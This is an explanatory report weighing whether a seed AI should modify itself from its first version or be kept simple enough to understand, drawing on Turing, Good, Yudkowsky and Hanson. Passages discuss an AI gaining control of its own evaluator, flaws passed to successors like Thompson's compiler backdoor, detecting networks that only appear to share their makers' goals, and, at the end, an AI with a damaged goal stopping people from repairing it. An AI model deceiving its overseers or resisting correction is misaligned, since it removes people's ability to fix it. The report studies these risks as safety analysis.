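# Should a seed AI modify itself from the start, or be kept simple enough to understand?

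## What is a seed AI, and what could it modify?

A seed AI is a first, limited artificial intelligence that its makers intend to grow into a far more capable one, partly by having it improve itself. The idea comes from research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of problems people handle. Writers on AI safety took it up because a system that rebuilds itself may end up very different from anything its makers examined. The makers must decide early whether to let the system rewrite its own workings from the first version or hold that ability back. They must also decide how simple to keep the first version so that they can explain and predict what it does. These decisions are separate, although people often treat them as one, because a simple system can still be hard to understand and modifying itself doesn't necessarily make a system incomprehensible.

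### Turing's child and Good's machine

The plan of starting small is about as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing considered how to program a computer to pass for a person in conversation. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working for fifty years and throwing nothing away, might write the adult mind by hand. He preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the mechanism might be easy to program. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) estimated that raising the child would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the 3,000 person-years needed to write the adult mind directly.

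Education fills the blank sheets in this scheme but doesn't change the mechanism. The experimenter changes the mechanism by building a child machine, teaching it, then building a different one and comparing the two. Turing likened the redesigns to mutation and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He noted that, unlike natural selection, an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

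In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

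*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) recounts the missing premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied: increases in intelligence have to bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. In symbols, generation *n* has capability *c*ₙ and the next has (1 + *r*ₙ)*c*ₙ. If *r*ₙ stays above some fixed positive value, capability grows without limit. If *r*ₙ shrinks quickly enough, capability levels off. Yampolskiy's example of levelling off is a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and, after a few more passes, nothing. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a process can repeatedly improve itself and still stop at a total gain of about 24%.

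Good's argument also begins with a machine already above human level. A seed AI has to reach that level first, which is a separate problem.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

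Self-modification means that a system changes the parts of itself that determine how it thinks, learns or chooses. Adding a fact to memory doesn't count. Recursive self-improvement is narrower, because the change must also make the system better at making further improvements. Yampolskiy excludes buying more memory chips, which makes a system faster but no better at improving itself. Inventing a faster type of memory would count. In 2015, before language models could write much usable code, he called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working example.

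Self-understanding is the part of Yudkowsky's definition that readers most easily misread. He meant the system's understanding of its own design, up to the ability to trace a line from the purpose of intelligence, through its own thought processes, to its source code. A system could fully meet his definition even if the people who built it did not understand it.

Yudkowsky also insisted that self-modification is no shortcut, because an unintelligent core cannot bootstrap itself to general intelligence. The benefits begin only once the AI has some intelligence to apply. Early on, the AI would concentrate on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by the programmers. At the bottom of his scale, it does no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code without changing what the code computes. At the next stage, it understands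 a few of its components and improves them, though this work serves mostly to gauge progress. It then takes over a significant portion of the labour, while the programmers' creativity still drives the project. At the top of the published scale, the AI makes roughly the same sort of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the list stops there, and that the obvious next stages are the AI matching and then surpassing the programmers. An AI that is "self-modifying from the start" therefore has the ability to change itself from the start, but may not accomplish much with it for a long while.

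Yudkowsky explained what would be new about a seed AI by dividing any process of improvement into an improver and a content base. In a *weakly self-improving* process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows, and existing content helps produce more. His main example is human culture. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so it accumulates faster and faster, but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed since modern humans appeared. Biological evolution is also weakly self-improving, because genes accumulate without making natural selection any smarter. In a *strongly self-improving* process, changes to the content directly raise the improver's intelligence.

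Yudkowsky didn't claim that strong self-improvement would outpace culture at every stage. Culture had a powerful improver from the beginning, the human mind, while a seed AI starts with a very feeble one, so its growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster than exponential later. Much depends on how many of its own parts the AI has already worked on. If it has reworked only a few small components, a rise in its general intelligence lets it rework those few again, which has little further effect.

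Other writers have used the term more loosely or more strictly. The loosest definition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes a seed AI as any "sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable machine intelligence" that uses its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, treats building a seed AI as a way to set the initial conditions for an intelligence explosion that people could survive. The strictest definition is in Trenor's earlier wording of *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It describes a seed AI as "distinguished by being built to self-modify from the start". Under that definition, a seed AI modifies itself from the start by definition, so whether it should is an open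 question only in something like Bostrom's sense, where the seed is whatever limited system comes first and grows.

Bostrom's phrase about a smarter version could also mean either that the old system edits itself in place or that it builds a new one, and the word *successor* covers both. Yampolskiy doubts that the difference is fundamental, because after several rounds most of the original source code may be gone, and it becomes hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests thinking of the system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

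### The parts a system could change

Designers commonly distinguish a system's architecture, which they design, from its content, which the system learns or stores. "Self-modifying" can refer to changes at very different levels of a system, and ordinary machine learning already makes some of these changes.

The shallowest part a seed AI could modify is its memory, which holds stored facts, records of past work and notes for later use. Nearly every learning system changes its memory in some form. But memory isn't fully separate from the machinery that does the reasoning. Turing imagined a child machine that stores propositions, including orders about method, such as to avoid a slower method once another has proved faster. He expected the machine to arrive at some of these orders from its own experience. Such an order is stored in memory with the facts, yet it changes how the machine reasons.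 Turing remarked in passing that mechanism and writing were almost the same thing for his purposes.

A seed AI could also modify its scaffold, which matters mainly for systems built on language models (neural networks that learn to predict text). The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure, such as drafting a fix, running the tests and trying again up to five times. Ordinary machine learning doesn't change the scaffold. Programmers revise it by hand, but a model with permission to edit files can revise it too. Because the scaffold is program text, people can at least compare the old and new versions.

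Weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour, and training consists of changing them. A training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats. Developers usually freeze the weights once training ends. Whether training counts as self-modification depends on what one includes in the system. If the system is the network and the training program together, it does alter the part that determines how it acts. But the training program alone determines the changes, and it stays the same throughout. Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's name for this arrangement, non-recursive optimization, in which one component optimizes another. By the earlier division, it is weak self-improvement, however impressive the final network is. A network that wrote its own training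 examples, or proposed edits to its own weights, would be a step away from this arrangement.

The learning algorithm, the rule that turns experience into changes, is a level deeper than the weights. In ordinary machine learning, people choose it in advance and it stays fixed for the whole run. Metalearning, or learning to learn, is a partial exception, in which a program tunes some of the rule's settings or picks which algorithm suits a problem. Yampolskiy still classes this as ordinary self-improvement, where performance may rise but the overall algorithm is unlikely to become a fundamentally more capable one. There is also typically an outer procedure that the program can't change.

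Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules can't change, and that learning changes only rules of a less pretentious kind, with "only an ephemeral validity". He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. Similarly, a program that rewrites its own learning rule still runs on a processor whose basic instructions stay the same. Some layer is always fixed, and the designer chooses how far down to put it.

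The evaluator is whatever decides whether to keep a proposed change, such as a test, a proof checker or a person. For Turing's child machines, it was the experimenter. In ordinary machine learning, it is a formula that scores errors during training and a set of held-back examples for checking the result, both chosen by people. Some developers also train a second network on human ratings and use its scores to train the first, so part of the evaluator is learned, though people still decide when to retrain it. Giving a system control of its evaluator seems more serious than giving it control of its weights, because a bad change to the evaluator may cause it to accept every later change, including bad changes to the weights that it could otherwise have rejected.

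The last part is the system's goals, which are what its choices aim at. In a conventional chess program, the goal is a few lines of code about checkmate, which practice doesn't change. A neural network often contains no such lines. Training shapes its weights and, through them, whatever the network ends up pursuing, so ordinary machine learning does change goals indirectly, and developers can't simply read off the result. Yampolskiy asks whether the goals and the verification module of a self-improving system must stay the same from generation to generation, like the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered, but he leaves the question open. The best-known attempt to do without permanently fixed parts is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile.

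### Small, self-modifying and understandable are different properties

In this report, a system is understandable if its makers can explain why it acts as it does and predict what it will do in new cases. Makers can sometimes predict more than they can explain. Turing, for example, thought the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Whether a system is understandable is also a separate question from how large it is and whether it modifies itself.

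Even a small program that never modifies itself can be opaque to someone who sees only its output. Turing had one running on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The program wasn't opaque to Turing, who had written it and could read it, so whether a system is understandable depends partly on what the observer gets to see.

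AIXI is small, fixed and, in a sense, very well understood. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, short enough to fit on a page. The agent considers every computable account of its environment, gives simpler accounts more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) describes AIXI as code that would already be a superintelligence if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. He adds that, as best anyone can tell, it would destroy the world. People understand AIXI well enough to expect this, but their understanding doesn't make it safer to run.

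Large systems vary just as much. A language model with frozen weights contains billions of numbers and modifies none of them, and nobody can more than partly explain how it produces most of its answers. A modern optimizing compiler can have millions of lines of code, which it doesn't modify either, but its maintainers can explain it part by part. The compiler's job is to improve programs, but as Yudkowsky points out, none of those improvements are self-improvements. The proposal for a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent (KANSI) amounts to the question of whether a powerful AI could resemble the compiler in this respect.

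Some programs that change themselves are easy to understand. A learning program a few lines long might halve its own step size whenever its error goes up. This changes how it learns, but a student could predict everything it does. Other small programs rewrite themselves in order to be hard to read. Certain computer viruses, for example, change their code with each copy so that detection software won't recognise them. Yampolskiy uses "self-modification" for this kind of change, and notes that its sole purpose is to alter how the code looks to somebody trying to understand it, while the underlying algorithm stays the same. Such a virus barely qualifies as self-modifying in the stricter sense of changing how a system thinks, learns or chooses.

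Yudkowsky expected his seed AI to begin in a primitive state, but he warned that primitive "does not mean architecturally simple." He thought even a feeble general intelligence might need many interlocking subsystems, and he blamed the search for a single simple principle for much of AI's record of failure. Turing had left the question open. He wrote that one might make the child machine as simple as the general principles allow or build in a complete system of logical inference from the beginning, and that opinions could differ about which was suitable.

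## Why build self-modification in from the start?

Most of the case for letting a seed AI modify itself from its first version comes from the third part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky writes there that natural selection assembled the brain with no intelligence to guide it, and that nearly all of the brain was in place by the time human intelligence appeared. But a seed AI could help build itself while most of it was still unbuilt, and Yudkowsky expected this to produce a fundamentally different kind of design.

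### Evolution never refactors

Refactoring a program means reorganising it without changing what it does, usually because its structure makes further changes awkward. Programmers do this routinely, although the program may not run at all until they have finished. Natural selection can't work this way, because it keeps a change only if the organism carrying it does well straight away. It therefore produces a thousand separate improvements far more easily than one pair of changes that help together but do harm apart.

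Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA spells out proteins in groups of three bases, called codons. There are 64 possible codons, but they specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so most amino acids have several codons each. Giving one of the spare codons a new meaning would let cells make new kinds of protein. But the spare codon already occurs all over the genome with its old meaning, so the change would damage a huge number of working proteins. A programmer would first replace every occurrence with an equivalent codon and then reassign the free one. Evolution would need millions of matching mutations at the same time. (Biologists do know of mitochondria and some microbes that read a few codons differently, so the barrier isn't absolute, but the code is otherwise nearly the same in all known life.)

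Parts that depend on each other present the same difficulty. Suppose a working eye needs five separate genes, and 20% of a population carries each one. If the genes vary independently, only 0.2⁵ of individuals, or 1 in 3,125, have all five. A gene that is useful only alongside the other four can't spread until those are common. Evolution therefore builds complicated organs by adding to what almost every member of the species already has, and the oldest parts become very hard to change.

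Deliberate thought is the newest layer of the human mind. Older systems, such as memory and vision, evolved without it, and it still has little access to them. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't watch a memory form or adjust an individual neuron. Yudkowsky called this pattern evolution's "design signature". It consists of a vast number of small optimizations within an overall organisation that suits deliberate thought rather badly.

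### A mind present at its own construction

Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI starting as crude subsystems that already work together as a complete but very feeble mind. The programmers would then elaborate the subsystems and occasionally reorganise them, using any intelligence the whole system showed, however slight, to help. For example, the AI could use its own reasoning to help form the categories it thinks with. Yudkowsky thought it unhealthy for programmers to do this permanently, but he didn't object to the AI doing it. The AI could also make small improvements that people neglect out of boredom.

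Yudkowsky thought an AI might eventually perceive code better than people do. Human programmers have a visual cortex but no equivalent for programs. He compared them to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time, and blamed this for how easily programs break. He proposed giving the AI a "codic modality", a sense for code somewhat like vision for images. It would cover everything from a simple teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware. With such a sense, an AI might surpass people at programming while still well below them in general intelligence.

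Nobody had built a codic modality when he wrote this. Language models have since become capable programmers by training on text that includes a lot of code, without anyone designing a special sense for code. This fits his expectation that programming ability could arrive early, but it suggests that an AI can acquire it through ordinary learning.

The comparison with evolution shows that intelligent designers have an advantage over blind selection, but it doesn't show that self-modification is needed from the start. Human programmers are already intelligent designers. They can refactor, and Yudkowsky himself points out that they can install several new components as one coordinated upgrade and prepare for components they haven't built yet. A team could therefore build a fixed system first and add self-modification later.

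The remaining argument for building self-modification in from the start is that it may be hard to add later. If a system's parts develop for years without the system inspecting them, it might later be about as able to inspect itself as a person is to observe their own neurons by introspection. This is a good reason to design the parts for inspection from the start, but a weaker reason to let the first version change them, since a system could read a full description of itself without being allowed to edit anything.

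### The epochs of improvement

Yudkowsky didn't expect the first version to change much in any case. He drew up several scales, each divided into epochs. One follows an AI as it rises from an optimizing compiler to nearly the equal of its programmers. Two others describe how well the AI understands code and how one improvement leads to another.

| Epoch | What the AI can do with code | How its improvements arise | Its share of the work |
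|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rewrites code without changing the algorithm | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to improve | Helps no more than an ordinary optimizing compiler |
| Second | Exchanges one algorithm for another with the same simple purpose | Searches for improvements, at a steeply rising cost | Improves a handful of components, without noticeably speeding up the project |
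| Third | Invents algorithms and tests them against simple internal measures | Always has many improvements in view, mostly minor ones | Does a significant portion, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| Fourth | Connects its concept of intelligence to its own source code, and can add a new kind of mental process | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see improvements it couldn't see before | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

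The scales measure different things, and an AI could be further along on one than on another. In the third epoch of the first scale, for example, an AI can invent an algorithm, but its inventions may all be worse than what the programmers have already written. In the second epoch of the middle scale, brute computing power is no longer enough. Yudkowsky described this as exponential investment for linear improvement. If each gain takes twice as much computing as the one before, the eleventh takes 1,024 times as much as the first, and even then the search finds only the kinds of improvement it could find at the outset.

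The AI starts to open up new possibilities for itself only in the fourth epoch of that scale. Whether the process can then continue without programmers depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky returned to this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson, mostly from 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's capability.) He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. If each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size, one improvement eventually yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. For *k* below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 doubles the value of the original improvement and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, although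 a real system would eventually run out of hardware or of things to improve.

An early seed AI has a *k* close to zero. In the debate, Yudkowsky called a newly built AI a baby that would almost immediately "flatline" if it had to improve itself. Like Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code, it would soon stop improving. The programmers have to use their own knowledge to improve the system until it is intelligent enough to continue by itself, and they get no benefit from recursion until then.

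A team that builds in self-modification from the start immediately takes on extra machinery and more ways for the system to go wrong, but because of this limit, it gains very little for an unknown length of time. Building it in early makes sense only if the team expects to reach an intelligent core and expects self-modification to be hard to add later. Yudkowsky expected both, but he admitted that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin.

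### Thinking about a change or trying it blind

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to build an AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that an AI able to modify itself deliberately would rarely have reason to use evolutionary computation. In this method, a program makes many copies of a candidate, alters them at random, tests them and makes new copies of the best. Evolution produced general intelligence without having any to begin with, and Yudkowsky granted that a programmer could in theory repeat the process inside a computer.

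He treated natural selection as the extreme case of a more general method, design-and-test, in which a designer proposes changes and keeps those that pass. In natural selection, no thought goes into the proposals, and each test takes a whole organism. Evolution can't test ten livers in one body and keep the best, so it needs ten bodies. A self-modifying AI could put thought into every proposal and test a single component at a time.

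In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has 1,000 units of computing to use on an improvement. Each test of a proposed change uses 10 units, and the AI can use the rest for thinking. With *n* proposals, each one gets 1,000/*n* − 10 units of thought. The AI could make one proposal with 990 units of thought, ten with 90 each, fifty with 10 each, or a hundred with none. Yudkowsky asked which was most likely to succeed but didn't give probabilities. The answer depends on how quickly extra thought improves a proposal, as two invented curves show.

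On the first curve, thinking has diminishing returns. A proposal given *t* units of thought succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01√*t*, so doubling the chance takes four times the thought. On the second curve, returns accelerate. The probability is *p* = 0.001 × 2^(*t*/100), which starts at 0.1% with no thought and doubles with every 100 units. If the proposals succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

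| How the AI spends 1,000 units | Success on the square-root curve | Success on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 try with 990 units of thought | 31.5% | 95.5% |
| 10 tries with 90 units each | 63.1% | 1.9% |
| 50 tries with 10 units each | 79.9% | 5.2% |
| 100 tries with no thought | 0% | 9.5% |

On the square-root curve, fifty quick tries do far better than one long one, and fifty is close to the best possible number. A hundred tries with no thought achieve nothing, because a proposal made without thought has no chance of success on this curve. On the exponential curve, the single long effort does much better. A moderate amount of thought per try is worse than none on that curve, because it reduces the number of tries without raising each one's chance of success enough to compensate.

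These results can reverse when testing uses much of the AI's resources. Suppose the AI is working on a large part of itself, and each test takes 400 units, which leaves room for two tries at most. Even on the square-root curve, one proposal with 600 units of thought succeeds 24% of the time, while the chance that at least one of two proposals with 100 units each succeeds is only 19%. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the argument that large components take a lot of resources to test, so the AI should think hard before each test, and blind mutation becomes practical only for something about as small as a sorting routine.

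He thought an AI would be the first designer free to choose how much computing to put into each idea, and that it might be able to concentrate all of it on one. Evolution can only try designs blindly. A company can put a thousand people on one design or divide them into ten competing teams, but it can't combine their brains into one larger brain.

Yudkowsky concluded that directed evolution, in which a designer sets the test, is a tool for "infant AIs", which have so little intelligence that they need many near-blind tries to make progress. He acknowledged that others disagreed. The two methods can also be combined. In more recent evolutionary searches, language-model agents write the mutations, so there are still a great many tries, but each has some thought behind it. His example also leaves out anything the AI learns from a failed test, which would make a series of tries more valuable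 than the independent ones in the table.

Yudkowsky also objected that evolution can destroy abilities and goals that the test doesn't measure. Suppose programmers mutate an AI blindly and keep the versions that play the best chess. A mutation that turns a general reasoning process into one that works only for chess will look like an improvement. Mutations could also remove a concern for human welfare, and the programmers couldn't detect the loss from chess games. An AI that considers a change before making it at least has a chance of noticing what the change would break, although keeping its goals the same through many changes is itself difficult.

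### Why build a seed AI at all?

In a 1998 online discussion, Billy Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that people couldn't impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex self-modifying system, but he took this as a reason not to build one. He instead proposed a tool with a single top-level goal, which would stop running once it had achieved that goal. It would lack full self-awareness, and although it could write and modify other programs, it could not recode itself while running. Brown conceded that this tool would have "a flatter enhancement trajectory" than a seed AI, but he thought people could build it much sooner and use it for many of the same purposes, including writing better AIs. He hoped it would help people enhance their own abilities before any AI could take over the world.

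Yudkowsky replied that somebody would eventually build a seed AI, so the important questions were when and who. He also thought Brown's design left out too much to be useful. An AI that breaks a problem into smaller ones has to set itself subgoals, even if its programmers supply only one goal at the top. Its components have to work with information about each other, and he saw no clear line between this and self-examination. The AI also has to learn which of its own methods work. He believed that EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules, would have collapsed without that ability.

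Yudkowsky considered having the AI redesign pieces of itself and leave people to install the changes. He doubted that an AI unable to examine itself could document the changes well enough for anyone to understand them. More generally, he saw a trade-off between usefulness and predictability. Brown wanted a system that could do things people can't, but that people could predict well enough to trust.

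Most of this reply defends self-observation, which is different from self-modification. An AI could record which of its methods succeed and use those more often without changing its code. Yudkowsky had a good answer to Brown's proposal to leave out self-awareness, but only a weak one to the ban on recoding. Later technology also favours Brown on this point. A language model with frozen weights can write and revise other programs, including code for training its successors. Yudkowsky's trade-off has held up better, because developers often can't predict what these models will do.

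### Hanson's objection: content over architecture

Hanson doubted that redesigning an AI's architecture would achieve much, whoever did it. He expected most of an AI's ability to come from accumulated content and computing power. One of his examples was Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built EURISKO and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, and added that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

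Hanson compared a mind to a city. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody deeply understands why it works so well. It works mostly because people have got many details right. Hanson saw no reason to expect a sudden theory of cities that would let a planner build a vastly better one from scratch, and he was sceptical of a sudden theory of minds for the same reason. He thought gradual improvement works best because the parts of a mind depend on each other so intricately.

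Hanson also cited the history of innovation. Economists who study it find that most of the value comes from many small advances, and that broadly useful ones are rare. When he summed up his position in 2011, the recent successes in AI seemed to him to come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

He also had a historical test case in the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. The case is limited evidence against a seed AI, because Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains, so Yudkowsky's distinction would class them as only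 weak self-improvement. It does show that a cycle of tools improving tools can stall even when the people running it have an excellent idea of what they want to build.

Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than a large stock of facts. He suggested replacing all the English words in Cyc with random symbols and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program changed in this way would play exactly as before, but he expected Cyc to retain little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

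Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times larger than one would expect for a primate of human size, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He thought this showed how much a change in the brain's design can achieve. Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture, which lets people accumulate one another's discoveries. Culture gives little benefit until a species has enough of the abilities that support it, such as language, so he thought a small initial difference could have enormous effects without any great advance in the brain's design.

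Language models support part of each position. Their abilities depend heavily on the quantity of text they train on, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But that content came from ordinary writing, and using it required a capable learning architecture. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's hand-entered knowledge well before they could use ordinary human writing, which turned out to be wrong. However, a language model's architecture usually stays fixed during training while its content grows, so to that extent a system can become much more capable without redesigning itself.

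Hanson granted that an AI able to change its own mental design would be something new. But he counted dozens of new influences on growth over the last few million years, and only three large, lasting increases in the overall growth rate: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He didn't think one more influence was enough reason to expect a fourth increase. If he is right, a team loses little by leaving its seed's architecture fixed, and would do better to work on what the seed learns.

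## Why keep the first version simple enough to understand?

Hanson doubted that a seed AI would gain much by rewriting its own architecture. Yudkowsky thought it might gain so much that nobody could correct it afterwards, so he cared a great deal about the first version. As Hanson summarised this reasoning near the end of their debate, a single AI might go from weak to unstoppable within a few weeks, and people could learn little about its later values by watching it while it was weak. Its makers would therefore need a theoretically clean architecture whose values they could predict in advance, almost to the standard of a proof. Such an architecture can be large as long as people can understand it.

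### What understanding buys

Understanding a system lets people predict what it will do in cases they haven't tested. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate what load would bring it down without driving that load across. Testing alone easily misses rare failures. A system that misbehaves in 1 case out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean results in a row, and even then their confidence applies only to the kinds of case they sampled.

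The usual illustration is a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot tanks in photographs. It did well until somebody tried it on new pictures. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the story may be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report, but adds that such failures are a serious concern for anyone who builds and tests neural networks.

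Understanding also helps people find the cause of a fault. A developer who knows that the tank network responds to the sky will photograph tanks in all kinds of weather, while one who sees only that it gives wrong answers might add more pictures from the same cloudy and sunny days, which would change nothing.

The goal itself is harder to check, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an AI controls the water pressure in a city and chooses by expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Raising the pressure improves the service by 10 points, and a burst main loses 100. If the true chance of a burst is 20%, raising the pressure is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the AI should leave it alone. An AI that wrongly puts the chance at 2% calculates 10 −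 2 = 8 and raises the pressure. An AI that has the chance right but counts a burst as a loss of only 10 also calculates 8 and raises it. Evidence about the pipes would correct the mistaken belief but not the mistaken goal, and people can't tell which mistake they have found unless they can inspect the AI's beliefs and goal separately.

*Effability principle* (2017), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes a similar argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function even if nobody writes one, but then "you just won't know where it is", so it would be wiser to write the function deliberately and know what it contains. The companion entry, *Understandability principle*, makes the broader claim that the more people understand of what goes on inside an AI, the more likely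 they are to align it. The entry itself says this may verge on an "applause light", a statement that wins approval without committing anybody to much. The principle becomes more useful when designers name the parts they most need to understand, which for a seed AI are the goal and the evaluator.

Researchers are also trying to get this kind of insight into systems that nobody designed to be readable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to describe the algorithms inside a neural network as training produces them. Developers could then, in principle, flag a network that only appeared to share their goals and train the deception out. They might also tell whether an answer looks good for the right reasons, unlike the tank network's answers. All this depends on several ingredients working as ARC hopes, including a precise definition of good behaviour. Developers would therefore still have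 to work out what they should want from the network, even if they had a complete view of its algorithms.

### A flaw that reaches every successor

A seed AI helps build its successor, so a fault in its judgement can affect both what it builds and whether it notices anything wrong. By contrast, a fault in a finished product usually stays in that product. If a spreadsheet program adds a column wrongly, its maker corrects the code without relying on the faulty program.

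In 1984, the programmer Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles a computer's login program. It also adds the code that does this to any new version of itself that it compiles. Once the flawed compiler has been built, the programmer can delete every trace of the flaw from the source code, and each compiler will still pass it to the next. Thompson's flaw was deliberate, but a seed AI could pass on an accidental one in much the same way if the flaw were in whatever it used to judge its successors.

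In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky required that a first version have no unrecoverable errors. He thought the programmers were nearly certain to make some errors, so he wanted an architecture that could recover from them. He distinguished between making one moral decision correctly, being able to learn such decisions, and wanting to learn them. If an AI can learn and wants to, a wrong view about one kind of case is a small risk, because the AI will accept the correction. If it doesn't want to learn, its programmers can't rely on it to accept any correction. They therefore most need to understand the part of the system that makes the AI accept correction. That part may be a small fraction of the system.

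Hanson expected more ordinary safeguards against dangerous AIs. Developers would have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did. They and their insurers would then test for harm and slow development where necessary. This could work well if AIs improve gradually and failures do little enough damage that somebody can pay for it. It offers little protection if one AI can overtake everyone else in a few weeks, so much of the case for understanding a seed AI beforehand depends on how quickly it could grow.

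### How small risks compound

Suppose each rewrite has a probability *e* of damaging the AI's goal without anyone noticing. The goal then survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Chance of undetected damage per rewrite | Goal intact after 10 rewrites | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A 1% risk of damaging the goal seems tolerable for a single rewrite, but after 69 rewrites the goal is as likely to be damaged as intact. For the goal to have a 90% chance of surviving a million rewrites, the risk per rewrite, *e*, would have to be about one in ten million.

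Understanding helps by lowering *e*. Suppose 5% of attempted rewrites would damage the goal, and the people checking them catch 80% of the damaging ones. The remaining 20% get through, so *e* is 1%. If a clearer design lets the checkers catch 98%, *e* falls to 0.1%. The goal's chance of surviving 100 attempts then rises from 37% to 90%, even though the AI proposes as many bad changes as before.

The formula holds only if the errors are independent, *e* stays constant and nobody repairs the damage later. Each condition could easily fail. *n* should also count only the changes that could affect the goal. Training a neural network involves an enormous number of tiny weight changes, and it would make no sense to assign each one a 1% chance of corrupting the goal.

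Errors at different rewrites might share a cause, so they might not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the evaluator has a blind spot that lets damage through at the first rewrite, and otherwise it never lets any through. The first rewrite carries the same 1% risk as in the table's top row, but the goal's chance of surviving 100 rewrites, or a million, is still 99%. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposes aiming for something like this, with no significant independent chance of catastrophe at each rewrite. He thought statistical tests, such as a candidate's average score on a set of problems, were unsuitable for changes that could alter how an AI represents or interprets its goals. He looked to mathematical proof instead, because a valid proof is as reliable as its axioms however many steps it has. If a design can avoid adding significant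 independent risk at each rewrite, nearly all the risk lies in what its makers assume at the start, which is another reason to understand the first version well.

Repair also changes the result greatly. Suppose *e* is 1%, but people have a 20% chance of finding and fixing a damaged goal at each following rewrite. The probability that the goal is intact then settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. This is reassuring only if the AI does no irreversible harm while its goal is damaged and lets people repair it. A capable AI with the wrong goal might have reasons to stop them.

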